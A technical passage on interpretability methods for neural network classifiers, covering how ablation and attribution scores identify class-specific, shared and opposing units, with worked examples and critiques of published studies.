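Leavitt and Morcos's warning about redundant units applies to any removal test that measures accuracy. Suppose that the panda logit exceeds the next highest by 5, and that two units for black eye patches each contribute 3 to that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 2, so the network still predicts "panda". Removing both puts the panda logit 1 below the other logit. If we rank units by how much accuracy falls when each is removed alone, both units score zero. Gradient times activation, computed for the difference between the two logits, would give each unit a score of 3, provided that the later layers act linearly.

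Retention tests have the opposite weakness. If we keep only one of the two eye-patch units and the network still recognises pandas, the other unit looks unnecessary, although the intact network uses both. Two different small sets of units may each be enough to recognise a class, so finding one doesn't prove it is the only one.

Redundancy varies between networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that a relatively large number of the 256 filters in their sentiment model influenced every prediction, and they describe the network's behaviour as redundant. In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, the 492 remaining channels could not make up for the loss of the top 20. Bau and colleagues ranked channels by removing them one at a time, which could have overlooked duplicated channels, but any such channels were not enough for the network to recognise the class reliably.

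A network's predictions can also stay the same after a removal because the ranking picked the wrong units. When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only 5 of 100 images. Removing at most ten filters with high conductance changed it for 97, so redundancy doesn't explain the first result. Comparing several rankings on the same images helps to tell a robust network from a poor choice of units.

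### Tests on vision transformers

Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and process them with alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, searched each image for a path of feed-forward neurons, one per layer, with a high joint attribution. Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 per cent in a ViT trained with labels, but by 26.5 per cent in a network of nearly identical structure that had been pretrained without labels. The same test can give very different results in two networks that differ mainly in their training.

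Wang and colleagues described each class by counting how often each neuron appeared in the paths of the class's images. In most layers, a few neurons appeared far more often than the rest. The researchers computed these counts on 80 per cent of the images. On the remaining 20 per cent, they kept the most frequent neurons and zeroed random shares of the others. Accuracy held up well even when they zeroed many neurons, and it was best when they kept five per layer. This is encouraging because the counts transferred to new images. But the description suggests that each test image kept the neurons of its own class, and if so, the choice of neurons depended on the correct label. Testing pelican images with the neurons kept for chainsaws would show how much that helped. The researchers also left the attention layers intact.

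Transformers have another way to compensate for missing units. Their normalisation layers divide the activations by a measure of their overall size. If removing units halves this size, the layer doubles the activations that remain, so a few units can partly stand in for those that are gone. Zhang prevents this by dividing by

$$\max(s_{\text{clean}},\, s),$$

where $s$ is the size after removal and $s_{\text{clean}}$ the size in the intact network on the same image. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) takes a different precaution. Because normalisation can mask changes in the logits, it measures accuracy instead. Removing the groups of nodes that its method had found lowered the accuracy of vision transformers by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random nodes.

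Zhang's retention test also avoids the problem with the single-class classifiers of Leino and colleagues. An optimisation procedure searched for a small set of nodes that reproduced the network's own decisions about a class, including the wrong ones, while all other nodes stayed at their mean activation. Training against the correct labels would have favoured sets that corrected the network's mistakes. Half of the test images came from the class and half from other classes. Across 100 classes, the selected nodes matched the network's decisions on about 90 per cent of these images, while random sets of the same size matched at most 67.9 per cent. The selected sets were not especially small, averaging 15 per cent of the 74,160 nodes in the unpruned network.

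The experiment with deleted weights compares classes, which the VGG16 study did not. Restoring the deleted weights in a class's own set of nodes reversed 93 per cent of the drop in that class's log-probability. Restoring the same number of weights from the sets of other classes, or from random nodes, reversed at most 42 per cent. For American alligators, the class with the largest drop in log-probability, accuracy fell from 92 to 48 per cent after the deletion and returned to 92 after the repair.

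Zhang also used five importance scores, computed on images of the class, to choose which weights to restore. Four of the scores were based on gradients. With the same number of weights restored, the best score undid 65 per cent of the damage, compared with 95 per cent for the optimised set. These scores rank weights instead of units, so the comparison with a class relevance profile is indirect. The result suggests that per-class importance scores identify much of what a class depends on but miss a substantial part that a direct search can find.

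## How to tell shared units from class-specific ones

The profile for chainsaws ranks units by their relevance to that class, but a highly ranked unit may be just as relevant to lawn mowers. Checking this requires comparing at least two rows of the relevance matrix, and usually all of them. Each column holds one unit's relevance to every class. A class-specific unit has one large entry in its column, a shared unit has several of the same sign, and an opposing unit has large entries of both signs. It is hard to decide which outputs to score, what counts as large, and whether 0.5 for one output means the same as 0.5 for another.

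### Scoring one output or all of them

The simplest relevance matrix scores each class's own output on that class's own images, such as the panda logit on pandas. A fuller version scores every output on every class. Let $s_{kj}(x)$ be the score of unit $j$ for output $k$ on image $x$. Its mean over the $n_d$ images of class $d$ is

$$T_{dkj} = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{x \in d} s_{kj}(x).$$

The simple matrix contains only the entries with $d = k$.

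Leaving out the other entries can hide most of what a unit does. Suppose that a unit in the last hidden layer responds to snow. Its mean activation is 4 on polar bears and 0 on pandas, and its weights are 0.5 to the polar bear logit and −1 to the panda logit. Its average gradient times activation is then:

| Images | Polar bear logit | Panda logit |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bears | 2 | −4 |
| Pandas | 0 | 0 |

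In the simple matrix, the unit scores 2 for polar bears and 0 for pandas, so it looks specific to polar bears. The −4 shows that its larger effect is to count against pandas when the picture shows a polar bear. Own-output scores show evidence against a class only when the unit is active on that class's own images, as the white-fur unit was on pandas, and taking absolute values hides even that evidence.

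The full version needs one backward pass per output for each image. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, that means 50 million passes instead of 50,000. This is manageable with few outputs. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, for example, scores every unit for all 12 cell types on each stretch of DNA. In the last hidden layer of a classifier with a linear readout, the full table needs no backward passes, because each entry is a weight times a mean activation.

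### A threshold for each class

Take three classes and four units with these own-output scores:

| Unit | Panda | Polar bear | Koala |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Unit A is specific to pandas, B is shared by all three classes, C is shared by pandas and polar bears, and D supports pandas but counts against polar bears. Applying a threshold of 0.3 to the absolute value of each score, while keeping its sign, sorts all four units correctly.

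The result depends on the threshold. At 0.55, B changes from being shared by every class to mattering to none. At 0.05, A becomes a shared unit. A single threshold also works badly if one class has larger scores throughout, so researchers may set one for each class. Setting it at half of the class's highest score would give thresholds of 0.45 for pandas, 0.3 for polar bears and 0.25 for koalas, which would again sort the four units correctly. But one exceptional unit with a score of 3 for pandas would raise that class's threshold to 1.5 and exclude all the others.

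*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses another rule, which finds the smallest number of classes that together cover a fixed share of a unit's total. The paper counts classes among the images that activate a unit most, so its version measures response. If the rule is applied to the sizes of the relevance scores instead, a share of 80 per cent gives one class for A, three for B, and two each for C and D. With a share of 95 per cent, A also has two.

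### Overlap between the highest-ranked units

Instead of setting a threshold, a researcher can take the $k$ highest-ranked units for each class and count how many appear on both lists. Some overlap would occur by chance. If the two lists were random draws from $M$ units, each of the $k$ units on one list would have a probability of $k/M$ of being on the other, so the expected overlap is

$$k \times \frac{k}{M} = \frac{k^2}{M}.$$

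For the 100 highest-ranked units out of 4,096, this is about 2.4 units.

A fixed $k$ gives every class the same number of important units. With $k = 2$, the lists in the example are A and C for pandas, C and B for polar bears, and B and A for koalas. Koalas have only one strong unit, so A makes their list with a score of just 0.1 and counts as shared with pandas. B is missing from the panda list despite its score of 0.5. Each pair of classes has one unit in common, which is the number expected by chance ($2^2/4 = 1$).

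Real networks vary in this way too. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network in which more than twice as many units were most selective for one class as for another. Selectivity measures response rather than relevance, but if the number of relevant units varies as much between classes, a fixed $k$ will leave important units off one class's list and include unimportant ones on another's.

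The formula $k^2/M$ also assumes that every unit is equally likely to appear on a list. Units that raise all logits or are strongly active on every image will appear on most lists, so any two classes will overlap by more than $k^2/M$. The average overlap between unrelated classes, such as pandas and chainsaws, is a stricter baseline.

A unit can also rank high without detecting anything informative about the class. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* simulated a network that used 16 units. Eight detected patterns that affected the true responses, and the other eight detected irrelevant patterns. Only about half of the eight units with the largest average relevance were informative, however much data was available. Two classes can therefore share a unit because the network relies on the same irrelevant pattern for both.

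### Entropy across classes

Entropy avoids both a threshold and a fixed list length by measuring how evenly a unit's relevance is spread over the classes. First, divide the sizes of the unit's scores by their total:

$$p_c = \frac{|r_{cj}|}{\sum_{c'} |r_{c'j}|}, \qquad H_j = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

The exponential $e^{H_j}$ is an effective number of classes. It is 1 if all the relevance belongs to one class and $K$ if $K$ classes have equal amounts. For the four units it is about 1.4 for A, 3 for B, and 2 for both C and D. Entropy therefore can't distinguish C, which two classes share, from D, which supports one class and opposes another. Computing entropy separately for the positive and negative scores does distinguish them, because C has two classes on the positive side and D has one on each side.

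Entropy also doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, so a unit with scores of 0.009, 0 and 0.001 has the same effective number of classes as A, 1.4. When there are many classes, small scores add up. A unit with a relevance of 0.9 to one class and 0.001 to each of 999 others has an effective number of classes of about 76, although one class matters 900 times as much as any other. Noise can easily produce such small scores, particularly in averages of absolute values.

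The audio study *What Do Neurons Listen To?* combines entropy with percentile cut-offs. For each neuron, it computes the proportion of each class's clips on which the neuron is active, and then the entropy of these proportions across classes. It keeps the 1 or 2 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy and assigns a neuron to a class if its activation probability for that class is high enough. Although the study calls these neurons class-specific, 26 of them are assigned to both "classical" and "jazz".

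Its numbers for spoken languages suggest that this is common. The network has 36,864 neurons, so 1 per cent is about 369. The six languages have an average of 199 "class-specific" neurons each, or about 1,195 assignments in total. If the neurons came from that 1 per cent, each belongs to more than three languages on average. The lowest 1 per cent is a relative cutoff, so when few neurons are selective, it includes neurons that respond to many classes. Like the class selectivity index, the information-based score in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) can be high for a neuron that separates a set of classes from the rest.

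### Cosine similarity between profiles

Cosine similarity compares two whole profiles instead of the entries for one unit. For classes $c$ and $d$ it is

$$\frac{\sum_j r_{cj}\, r_{dj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j r_{cj}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j r_{dj}^2}},$$

which is 1 if the profiles are proportional. In the example, the similarity is 0.30 between pandas and polar bears, 0.52 between pandas and koalas, and 0.53 between polar bears and koalas. Pandas seem closer to koalas than to polar bears, even though they share C with polar bears.

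The separate products $r_{cj} r_{dj}$ show why. For pandas and polar bears, B adds 0.25 and C adds 0.36, but D subtracts 0.25. For polar bears and koalas, the entire similarity comes from B. A cosine near zero can therefore mean that two classes share no units, or that shared and opposing units cancel out. Listing the largest products distinguishes these cases and identifies the units.

Taking absolute values raises the similarity between pandas and polar bears from 0.30 to 0.72, because D now counts as shared. It also makes unrelated profiles look similar, because the products of their entries can't be negative. For example, if the entries of two long profiles are independent and follow an exponential distribution, their cosine is about 0.5.

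### Ten digits and 800 units

Neuroscientists often compare a network with a brain by testing whether the pairs of stimuli that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) argue that two systems can match on this test even if they distribute the encoding of stimuli differently across their units. Both entropy and cosine similarity appear in their critique.

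Small networks learned to recognise handwritten digits, some with ordinary training and some with an extra loss term that made units with the same preferred digit respond more alike. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent, and the usual similarity scores barely changed. One was 0.958 with ordinary training and 0.961 with the extra term.

Bertram and colleagues then looked for differences in how the networks used their units. For each digit, they took 200 correctly classified images and averaged the absolute gradient of that digit's logit times the activation. This gave a matrix of 10 digits by 800 units. A similar calculation gave a matrix of 10 digits by 32 channels. They report the entropy of each row, averaged over the digits, and the overlap, which is the mean cosine similarity over all 45 pairs of digits:

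| Measure | Ordinary training | Extra loss term |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, 800 units | 5.919 | 5.756 |
| Overlap, 800 units | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Entropy, 32 channels | 3.232 | 3.097 |
| Overlap, 32 channels | 0.902 | 0.889 |

Each figure is an average over 20 training runs, and every difference except the last is statistically significant. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the extra term produced more class-specific circuits.

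The entropy measures how many units each digit uses. Its exponential, the effective number of units per digit, fell from about 372 to 316. The entropy would be the same even if all ten digits relied on the same 316 units, so only the overlap, which fell by 0.056, is evidence about sharing.

The overlap is also hard to interpret as a measure of how much the digits share. It uses absolute scores and only each digit's own logit, so a unit that supports "3" and counts against "8" looks shared. Since the 800 units feed the logits directly, each score is the absolute value of a weight times a mean activation. The extra loss term acts on the activations, so some of the drop in overlap may reflect how the units respond rather than how the network uses them.

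Pooling over positions makes a much larger difference than the extra loss term. The 800 units are the same 32 channels at 25 positions each. The overlap is 0.46 when each position counts as a unit and 0.90 when each channel does. It is probably higher for channels because digits use many of the same ones at different places in the image. The comparison is inexact, though, because the channel scores use activations from before the ReLU.

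### Subtracting the mean across classes

Units that matter equally to every class can make all profiles look alike, as B did. Subtracting each unit's mean across the $K$ classes removes this common part:

$$\tilde r_{cj} = r_{cj} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'} r_{c'j}.$$

| Unit | Panda | Polar bear | Koala |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

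Centring removes B entirely. C's largest entry is then for koalas, a class to which C had no relevance. A negative entry after centring means only that the unit matters less to this class than to the average class. It isn't evidence against the class, so a search for units that oppose a class should use the original scores.

Whether B should disappear depends on what it does to the other logits. If B adds 0.5 to all three logits on every image, the softmax cancels its effect, so nothing is lost if B disappears. But if later layers combine B with other units, B might add 0.5 only to the correct logit on each image, whether panda, polar bear or koala. Its own-output scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases.

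Subtracting the mean over outputs on the same images, as Shrikumar and colleagues do, avoids erasing such a unit:

$$\tilde T_{dkj} = T_{dkj} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k'} T_{dk'j}.$$

Subtracting the mean gives zero everywhere in the case where B raises every logit. In the other case, it leaves 0.33 for the correct class and −0.17 for each of the others. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* also subtracts the mean for each input. The correction requires the full set of scores, so a researcher with only own-output scores can't make it.

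### Whether scores for different outputs are comparable

Comparing a unit's relevance to pandas with its relevance to koalas assumes that the two logits have a common scale. If they don't, one remedy is to divide each class's profile by the sum of its absolute scores. B's scores then become 0.2 for pandas, 0.31 for polar bears and 0.83 for koalas, so B looks mainly relevant to koalas even though it affects all three logits equally. Both sets of scores are correct, since B raises each logit by the same amount but provides most of the support for koalas, where other units contribute little.

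Explanations can be inconsistent with each other as well as differ in scale. In *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020) sought to explain which input features separate groups of data points, such as cell types, and required the explanations to be symmetric and transitive. Symmetry means that the explanation for going from group 1 to group 2 is the reverse of the one for going back. Transitivity means that the explanations for going from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 add up to the one for going from 1 to 3.

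To compare with their own method, they trained a classifier to recognise the groups and averaged integrated gradients over pairs of points. To explain the step from group 1 to group 2, they used the group 2 output, with points from group 1 as baselines. The explanations were inconsistent because each direction used a different output. Averaging over all the outputs gave zero for every feature, and leaving one or both groups' outputs out of the average made the explanations inconsistent again.

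We would expect the zeros if the outputs were probabilities. Probabilities add up to one, so anything that raises some of them lowers the others by the same total, and the gradients over all outputs sum to zero. For the same reason, if the relevance matrix uses probabilities as the target outputs, a unit that supports one class on an image must oppose at least one other class on that image. Some opposition is therefore mathematically necessary and not a finding about the network.

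Plumb and colleagues state that integrated gradients is symmetric and transitive as long as the output stays fixed. This is true of the total over all features but not always of each feature. For the output $F = x_1 x_2$, going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and then to $(1,1)$ attributes a total of 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, while going straight from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ attributes 0.5 to each.

For hidden units, attributions of logit differences on a common set of images satisfy both conditions exactly, because the gradient, gradient times activation, and conductance with fixed baselines are all linear in the target output. A unit's score for "panda minus polar bear" is therefore the negative of its score for "polar bear minus panda", and adding its scores for "panda minus polar bear" and "polar bear minus koala" gives its score for "panda minus koala". Subtracting one class's own-output profile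 from another's is not guaranteed to show what separates the two classes, because both the output and the images change.

### Four reasons why a unit looks shared

Knowing that two classes share a unit doesn't explain why they share it. Unit C, which matters to the panda and polar bear classes, may detect a visible feature of both, such as white fur. It may detect their parent category, bears. It may detect two unrelated things, such as bamboo in the panda photographs and ice in the polar bear ones. Or, if its scores for the other logits are also high on the same images, it may raise all the logits. Zeroing C would confirm that both classes' logits depend on it, but wouldn't show which of these explanations is right.

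A unit that affects all outputs about equally is the easiest to identify. Its scores nearly vanish when you subtract their mean over outputs, and zeroing the unit should barely change the probabilities.

To tell whether a unit detects a visible feature or a parent category, the researcher needs pictures that have one without the other. If C detects white fur, it should be active on a white dog but not on a brown bear, and the reverse should hold if it detects bears. Recolouring the fur in a panda photograph tests the same thing and also shows whether the unit's relevance to the panda logit changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, distinguishes descriptive methods from interventions like this one, which can support causal claims.

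Class names are a poor guide to whether the classes share a visible feature. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied 512 channels of a network that recognises scenes. They marked the image regions where each channel was most active and searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched those regions. One channel matched "cradle or bus or fire escape", three seemingly unrelated things that all have vertical rails. Another channel, which an earlier method had labelled a bullring detector, responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

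Mu and Andreas inspected 128 channels by hand. For 28 of them, the concepts in the channel's description had no obvious connection in meaning but looked alike. Someone who read only the labels might have concluded that each of these channels responded to unrelated things. However, even with up to ten concepts per channel, the overlap between the active regions and the best description averaged only 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the descriptions leave much of the channels' behaviour unexplained.

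Centring scores within a group of related classes gives a first indication of which units the parent category shares. Centred over all three classes, C's scores are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, but centred over the two bears alone, both are zero. C therefore separates bears from koalas but not one bear from the other. D's scores for the bears stay at 0.5 and −0.5 when centred within the group, so D helps to tell the two bears apart.

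*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* applies this idea in a series of tests, first on all cell types and then on smaller groups of similar ones. The procedure selected 112 of the network's 352 channels. Those in the first layer were mostly specific to one cell type, while related types, such as the neural ones, often shared channels in layers 2 to 4. The patterns for neural cell types also tended to match the binding sites of the SOX family of proteins. Categories with a common parent may therefore also have an input feature in common, and centring alone doesn't separate the two.

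The boundary between a category and unrelated concepts can also be unclear. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to aeroplanes and airports, which could count as two concepts or as the single concept of aviation.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features, such as cats and cars in an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). One proposed explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more useful concepts than units and must therefore combine several in one unit. When two classes share a polysemantic unit, both outputs depend on it, but the classes may be unrelated.

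*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a check based on where a unit gets its input. For each of the 100 images that activate the unit most, the method scores every unit in the layer below by gradient times activation, with the original unit's activation as the target. If the unit detects two unrelated things, it should depend on different lower units for each, and the images should form separate clusters by these scores. In networks trained on ImageNet, this divided one unit's images into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipsticks and boars. The clusters were visually more coherent than those based on the activations of the whole layer, which also depend on other things in the picture.

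For unit C, the same calculation on panda and polar bear photographs would show whether the clusters follow the two classes. The clustering step returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, so two clusters are meaningful only if the distance between them is large compared with the distances within them. Separate clusters could also come from one object in two views, such as a bear's face from the front and from the side, so the researcher still has to look at the pictures. Dreyer and colleagues used other neural networks to judge visual similarity and left tests with people to future work.

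Estimates of how common polysemantic units are depend heavily on which activations researchers examine. Mu and Andreas looked only at the highest activations and classed 31 per cent of their 128 channels as polysemantic. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also inspected 128 units but included lower activations, and the share rose to about 85 per cent. A class average includes images at every level of activation, so even if C's highest activations all occur on images of bears, its relevance to polar bears may come partly from weaker responses to ice.

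## What studies have found about shared units, and what chance can explain

Several studies report units that more than one class shares, but they use different scores and criteria. Some measure only how strongly a unit responds to each class, which doesn't show whether the network uses the response. Much of the evidence comes from work with aims other than finding shared units. Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, predicted which units would matter for recognizing animals that a network had never seen. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, changed single units and used an image generator to visualize the result.

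| Study | Network | Score | Criterion of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhamdhere and colleagues | Image classifier and sentiment model | Attribution (conductance) | High score on inputs with different labels |
| Selvaraju and colleagues | VGG-16 trained on animals | Attribution (gradient) | Indirect: attributes predict relevance to new classes |
| Wehrheim and colleagues | ResNet-50, five dog breeds | Change in probability after altering a unit | Average change above 0.15 for several breeds |
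| *What Do Neurons Listen To?* | Audio transformer | Activation | Neuron assigned to both classes |
| Zhang, single units | Vision transformer | Attribution to choose units, activation to compare classes | Entropy across classes |
| Zhang, class circuits | Vision transformer | Search for a small sufficient set of nodes | Node in at least 90 of 100 sets |

### Filters for glare, red regions and sentiment

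In an Inception network trained on ImageNet, Dhamdhere and colleagues found a filter with high conductance on patches of glare and a later filter with high conductance on red regions. They illustrate each with two photographs and note that such filters matter for images with different labels, which is plausible because many kinds of object are shiny or red. They do not say how many of the 5,484 filters are shared, or how high a conductance has to be to count.

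They also looked at filters chosen for one label in their retraining test. A filter chosen for meerkats had high conductance on pictures of titis, which are small monkeys, and one chosen for cheeseburgers had high conductance on bagels. The researchers picked these pictures because the conductance was high, and the filters seem sensible because the pairs look alike. But with 1,000 labels, the pictures on which a filter's conductance is highest will rarely all share a label. Averaging over all the titi pictures would better test whether the filter matters to the class.

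The evidence from the sentiment model is more systematic. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed the conductance of its 256 filters on about 4,000 sentences from film reviews. They recorded only the sign of each value, treating values within 0.01 of zero as neutral. Very few filters had positive conductance on some sentences and negative conductance on others. They call this a division of labour, with most filters capturing either positive or negative sentiment. Because they examined sentences individually, the result can't be explained by positive and negative values cancelling out in an average.

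The architecture may partly explain this result. Only ten neurons lie between the filters and the output, so the weights after a filter largely determine the direction of its effect on the output. A filter that supports one sentiment can also be relevant to both classes. If the outputs for positive and negative sentiment move in opposite directions, a filter that supports one counts against the other, which makes it an opposing unit.

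Some filters respond to phrasing that occurs in both favourable and unfavourable reviews. The researchers found three filters that responded strongly to "not good" and searched for other sentences on which these filters had high conductance. Many of those sentences contained a negation or a qualification, and some were favourable, such as one that calls a film "nothing if not sincere".

### One unit that affects four dog breeds

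Wehrheim and colleagues studied the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. They measured the effect of altering each unit instead of using average activations or gradients. An image generator first produced a picture of a breed, such as a pug, and the classifier computed its activations. The researchers then altered one activation, and a linear model translated the altered set into the generator's internal code. The generator produced a new picture from this code, and the classifier processed it. A unit's score for a breed is the resulting change in that breed's probability, averaged over 100 pictures.

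A unit counted as relevant to a breed if the average change exceeded 0.15. Several units were relevant to only one breed, and a few to more than one. The most widely shared unit had a strong effect for Chihuahuas, Weimaraners, pugs and schnauzers, but not for Border collies. Shared units can correspond to visible features such as colour or snout length.

The method measures the effect of a visual change associated with a unit, which may differ from the effect of the unit itself because redrawing the picture also changes many other activations. For example, if light fur and short snouts tend to occur together in the generated pictures, altering a unit for light fur may also shorten the snout, and the shorter snout may change the classifier's output.

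The fixed threshold is also harder to reach for breeds that the network recognises with great confidence. Lowering a probability from 0.60 to 0.45 takes a drop of about 0.6 in the breed's logit relative to the alternatives, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.84 takes a drop of about 2.9. A high-confidence breed could therefore seem to have no relevant units. This might be why no single unit had much effect on Border collies, although the network may also encode them differently. The changes in probability across units were similar for Chihuahuas, Weimaraners and pugs, and different for schnauzers and Border collies.

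### Audio neurons that respond to two classes

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* uses activations, so its lists of shared neurons show which neurons respond to more than one category. Its network learned from unlabelled sound. The study assigned an average of about 70 neurons to each music genre, and "classical" and "jazz" shared 26.

The study gives no chance level for this overlap, but we can estimate one. The neurons come from the roughly 369 with the lowest entropy. If each genre had 70 neurons drawn at random from that group, the two would share about $70^2/369$, or 13, on average. The observed overlap is only twice that. It is 200 times the overlap expected from random draws across all 36,864 neurons in the network, which is $70^2/36{,}864$, or about 0.13, but that comparison is less fair because the preselection alone makes overlap likely.

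Before ablation, the classifier recognised every classical and jazz clip. Zeroing the 26 shared neurons produced gains for "country" and "pop" that zeroing random neurons did not, but the paper reports no drop for "classical" or "jazz". The neurons therefore affect classification, but the experiment doesn't show that the classifier needs them to recognise classical or jazz. The evidence is better for emotions in speech, where zeroing 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy on both and changed the other emotions only slightly.

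Other overlaps suggest what the neurons respond to. Neurons for female speakers in one dataset were often also among those for female speakers in another, though training had never used gender labels. But a category sometimes shared more neurons with a different sound than with the same category in another dataset. "Train" shared more with "wind", probably because trains are often recorded outdoors, and "cough" shared more with "dog".

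The results for languages hint that shared neurons reflect parent categories, in this case language families. German and English shared many neurons, as did Spanish, French and Italian. The study connects this with how the Germanic and Romance languages pronounce unstressed vowels. But Russian, a Slavic language, also shared many neurons with the Romance group, so language family can't fully explain the sharing.

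### Fifty units per class in a vision transformer

Zhang chose the 50 most relevant units for each class in the last block of a vision transformer. Each unit's score was the absolute value of the gradient of the class's logit times the unit's deviation from the mean. Zhang measured how widely the chosen units responded by the entropy of their peak activations over the classes. The average entropy was 3.23, out of a maximum of 6.91 for 1,000 classes. Its exponential, the effective number of classes, is about 25.

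A unit that matters for recognizing alligators, for example, may respond to a couple of dozen classes. We can't conclude that it matters to all of them, because attribution was used to select the unit, but its spread across classes was measured only by activation. The number of classes also depends on training, since further training without any pruning raised the entropy to 3.40, or about 30 classes.

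Choosing a fixed number of units per class guarantees some sharing. The block has 3,072 units to choose from, so lists of 50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would contain 50,000 entries, and the average unit would appear on about 16 lists even if the lists were random. Sharing is informative only if some units appear on far more lists than that, or if related classes share more units than unrelated ones do.

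Zhang compared the overlap between class circuits, the small sets of nodes that reproduce the network's decisions about a class, with the overlap expected by chance. Across 100 classes, 2.66 per cent of the network's nodes, or about 1,970, appeared in at least 90 circuits. This is about 14 times what random circuits of the same sizes would share. These nodes make up about 18 per cent of an average circuit. They may be needed to process every image, so the overlap doesn't show that any two classes share a visible feature.

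Circuits for classes from the same semantic group overlapped more than circuits for classes from different groups. This difference is better evidence that related classes share units than overlap alone, because processing common to all images would raise both overlaps equally. It doesn't show whether the shared nodes represent the parent category or features that its members happen to have in common.

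### Relevance predicted from attributes

Selvaraju and colleagues offer indirect evidence from VGG-16, which they trained on 40 animal species. They computed the gradient of a species' score with respect to each channel of the last convolutional layer, averaged over positions. The rank correlation of these gradients averaged 0.817 between two images of the same species and was 0.076 between species. The gradients for different species were therefore nearly unrelated overall, but a few of the 512 channels could still be strongly shared.

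The dataset describes each species by 85 attributes. Selvaraju and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted a species' gradients from its attributes, and tested it on species left out of the fit. In experiments on mammals and birds, the predictions had rank correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 with the measured gradients. If each species relied on channels that no other species used, a new species' attributes would not help predict which channels matter to it.

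Part of this success needs no attributes, however. Even the average profile of the known species would resemble a new one somewhat, because all profiles have a small component in common. Let $w$ be the correlation within a species, $\rho$ the correlation between species, and $K$ the number of species in the average. Treating the rank correlations as ordinary ones, the average profile has a correlation with an image of a new species of about

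$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\big(w + (K-1)\rho\big)/K}}.$$

Five of the 40 species were used for testing, so $K = 35$ and the result is about 0.24. A prediction that ignored the attributes would therefore reach the lower end of the reported range. Only correlations well above 0.24 are evidence that species that share attributes also share channels.

The researchers then added outputs for ten species that the network had never seen, training the new output weights so that the gradients matched the predicted ones. Choosing among all 50 species, the extended network recognised 35.3 per cent of pictures of the new species and 75.5 per cent of the known ones. Guessing would be right for 2 per cent. The existing channels evidently work for new species too. But training forced the new outputs to rely on the predicted channels, so that reliance is not an independent finding.

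### How many scores pass by chance

None of these criteria directly limits how many units look shared by accident, and the risk grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose a researcher averages the scores of 4,096 units over each of 1,000 classes and tests whether each average differs from zero, which makes about 4.1 million tests. If every true average were zero, tests at the 5 per cent level would still give false positives 5 per cent of the time, so about 205,000 scores would pass.

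These false positives would spread over the whole layer. Each unit would pass for about 50 classes, with a positive score for about 25 and a negative score for about 25, so almost every unit would look both shared and opposing.

The probability of at least one false positive among all the tests is the family-wise error rate. With $m$ independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no real effects, it is

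$$1 - 0.95^m,$$

which is 40 per cent for 10 tests and 99.4 per cent for 100. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. It keeps the family-wise error rate at 5 per cent or less, even when the tests depend on one another. For 4.1 million tests, the level becomes about 0.000000012, and an average has to lie about 5.7 standard errors from zero to pass.

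With 50 images per class, many real effects would fail. An average over 50 images lies $\sqrt{50}/v$ standard errors from zero, where $v$ is the coefficient of variation. A unit with real relevance would therefore pass if $v$ is 1 (7.1 standard errors) but fail if $v$ is 2 (3.5 standard errors).

It is easier to claim falsely that two classes share a unit than that a unit is relevant to one class, because a unit with one real score and one false one looks shared. Suppose that all 4,096 units really support pandas and none is relevant to polar bears. At the 5 per cent level, about 205 units would pass the test for polar bears by chance. About half of those would have a positive score, so the researcher would wrongly report about 102 units as shared. A claim that two classes share a unit therefore requires both scores to pass at the corrected level.

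With enough images, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so a criterion for substantial relevance needs a minimum size as well as a significance test. Wehrheim and colleagues' threshold of 0.15 sets a minimum size, and it probably excludes most chance results too. If the changes in probability had a standard deviation of 0.3 across images, an average over 100 images would have a standard error of 0.03, and the threshold would be five standard errors from zero. A Bonferroni correction for their 10,240 combinations of unit and breed would require about 4.6 standard errors.

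### Testing groups of units from the top down

Correlated units can also be missed. When two units are near-duplicates, a test that measures what each unit adds to the rest can overlook both, as can single-unit ablation. Testing each unit without accounting for the others avoids this but also picks up units that merely tend to be active at the same time as an important one.

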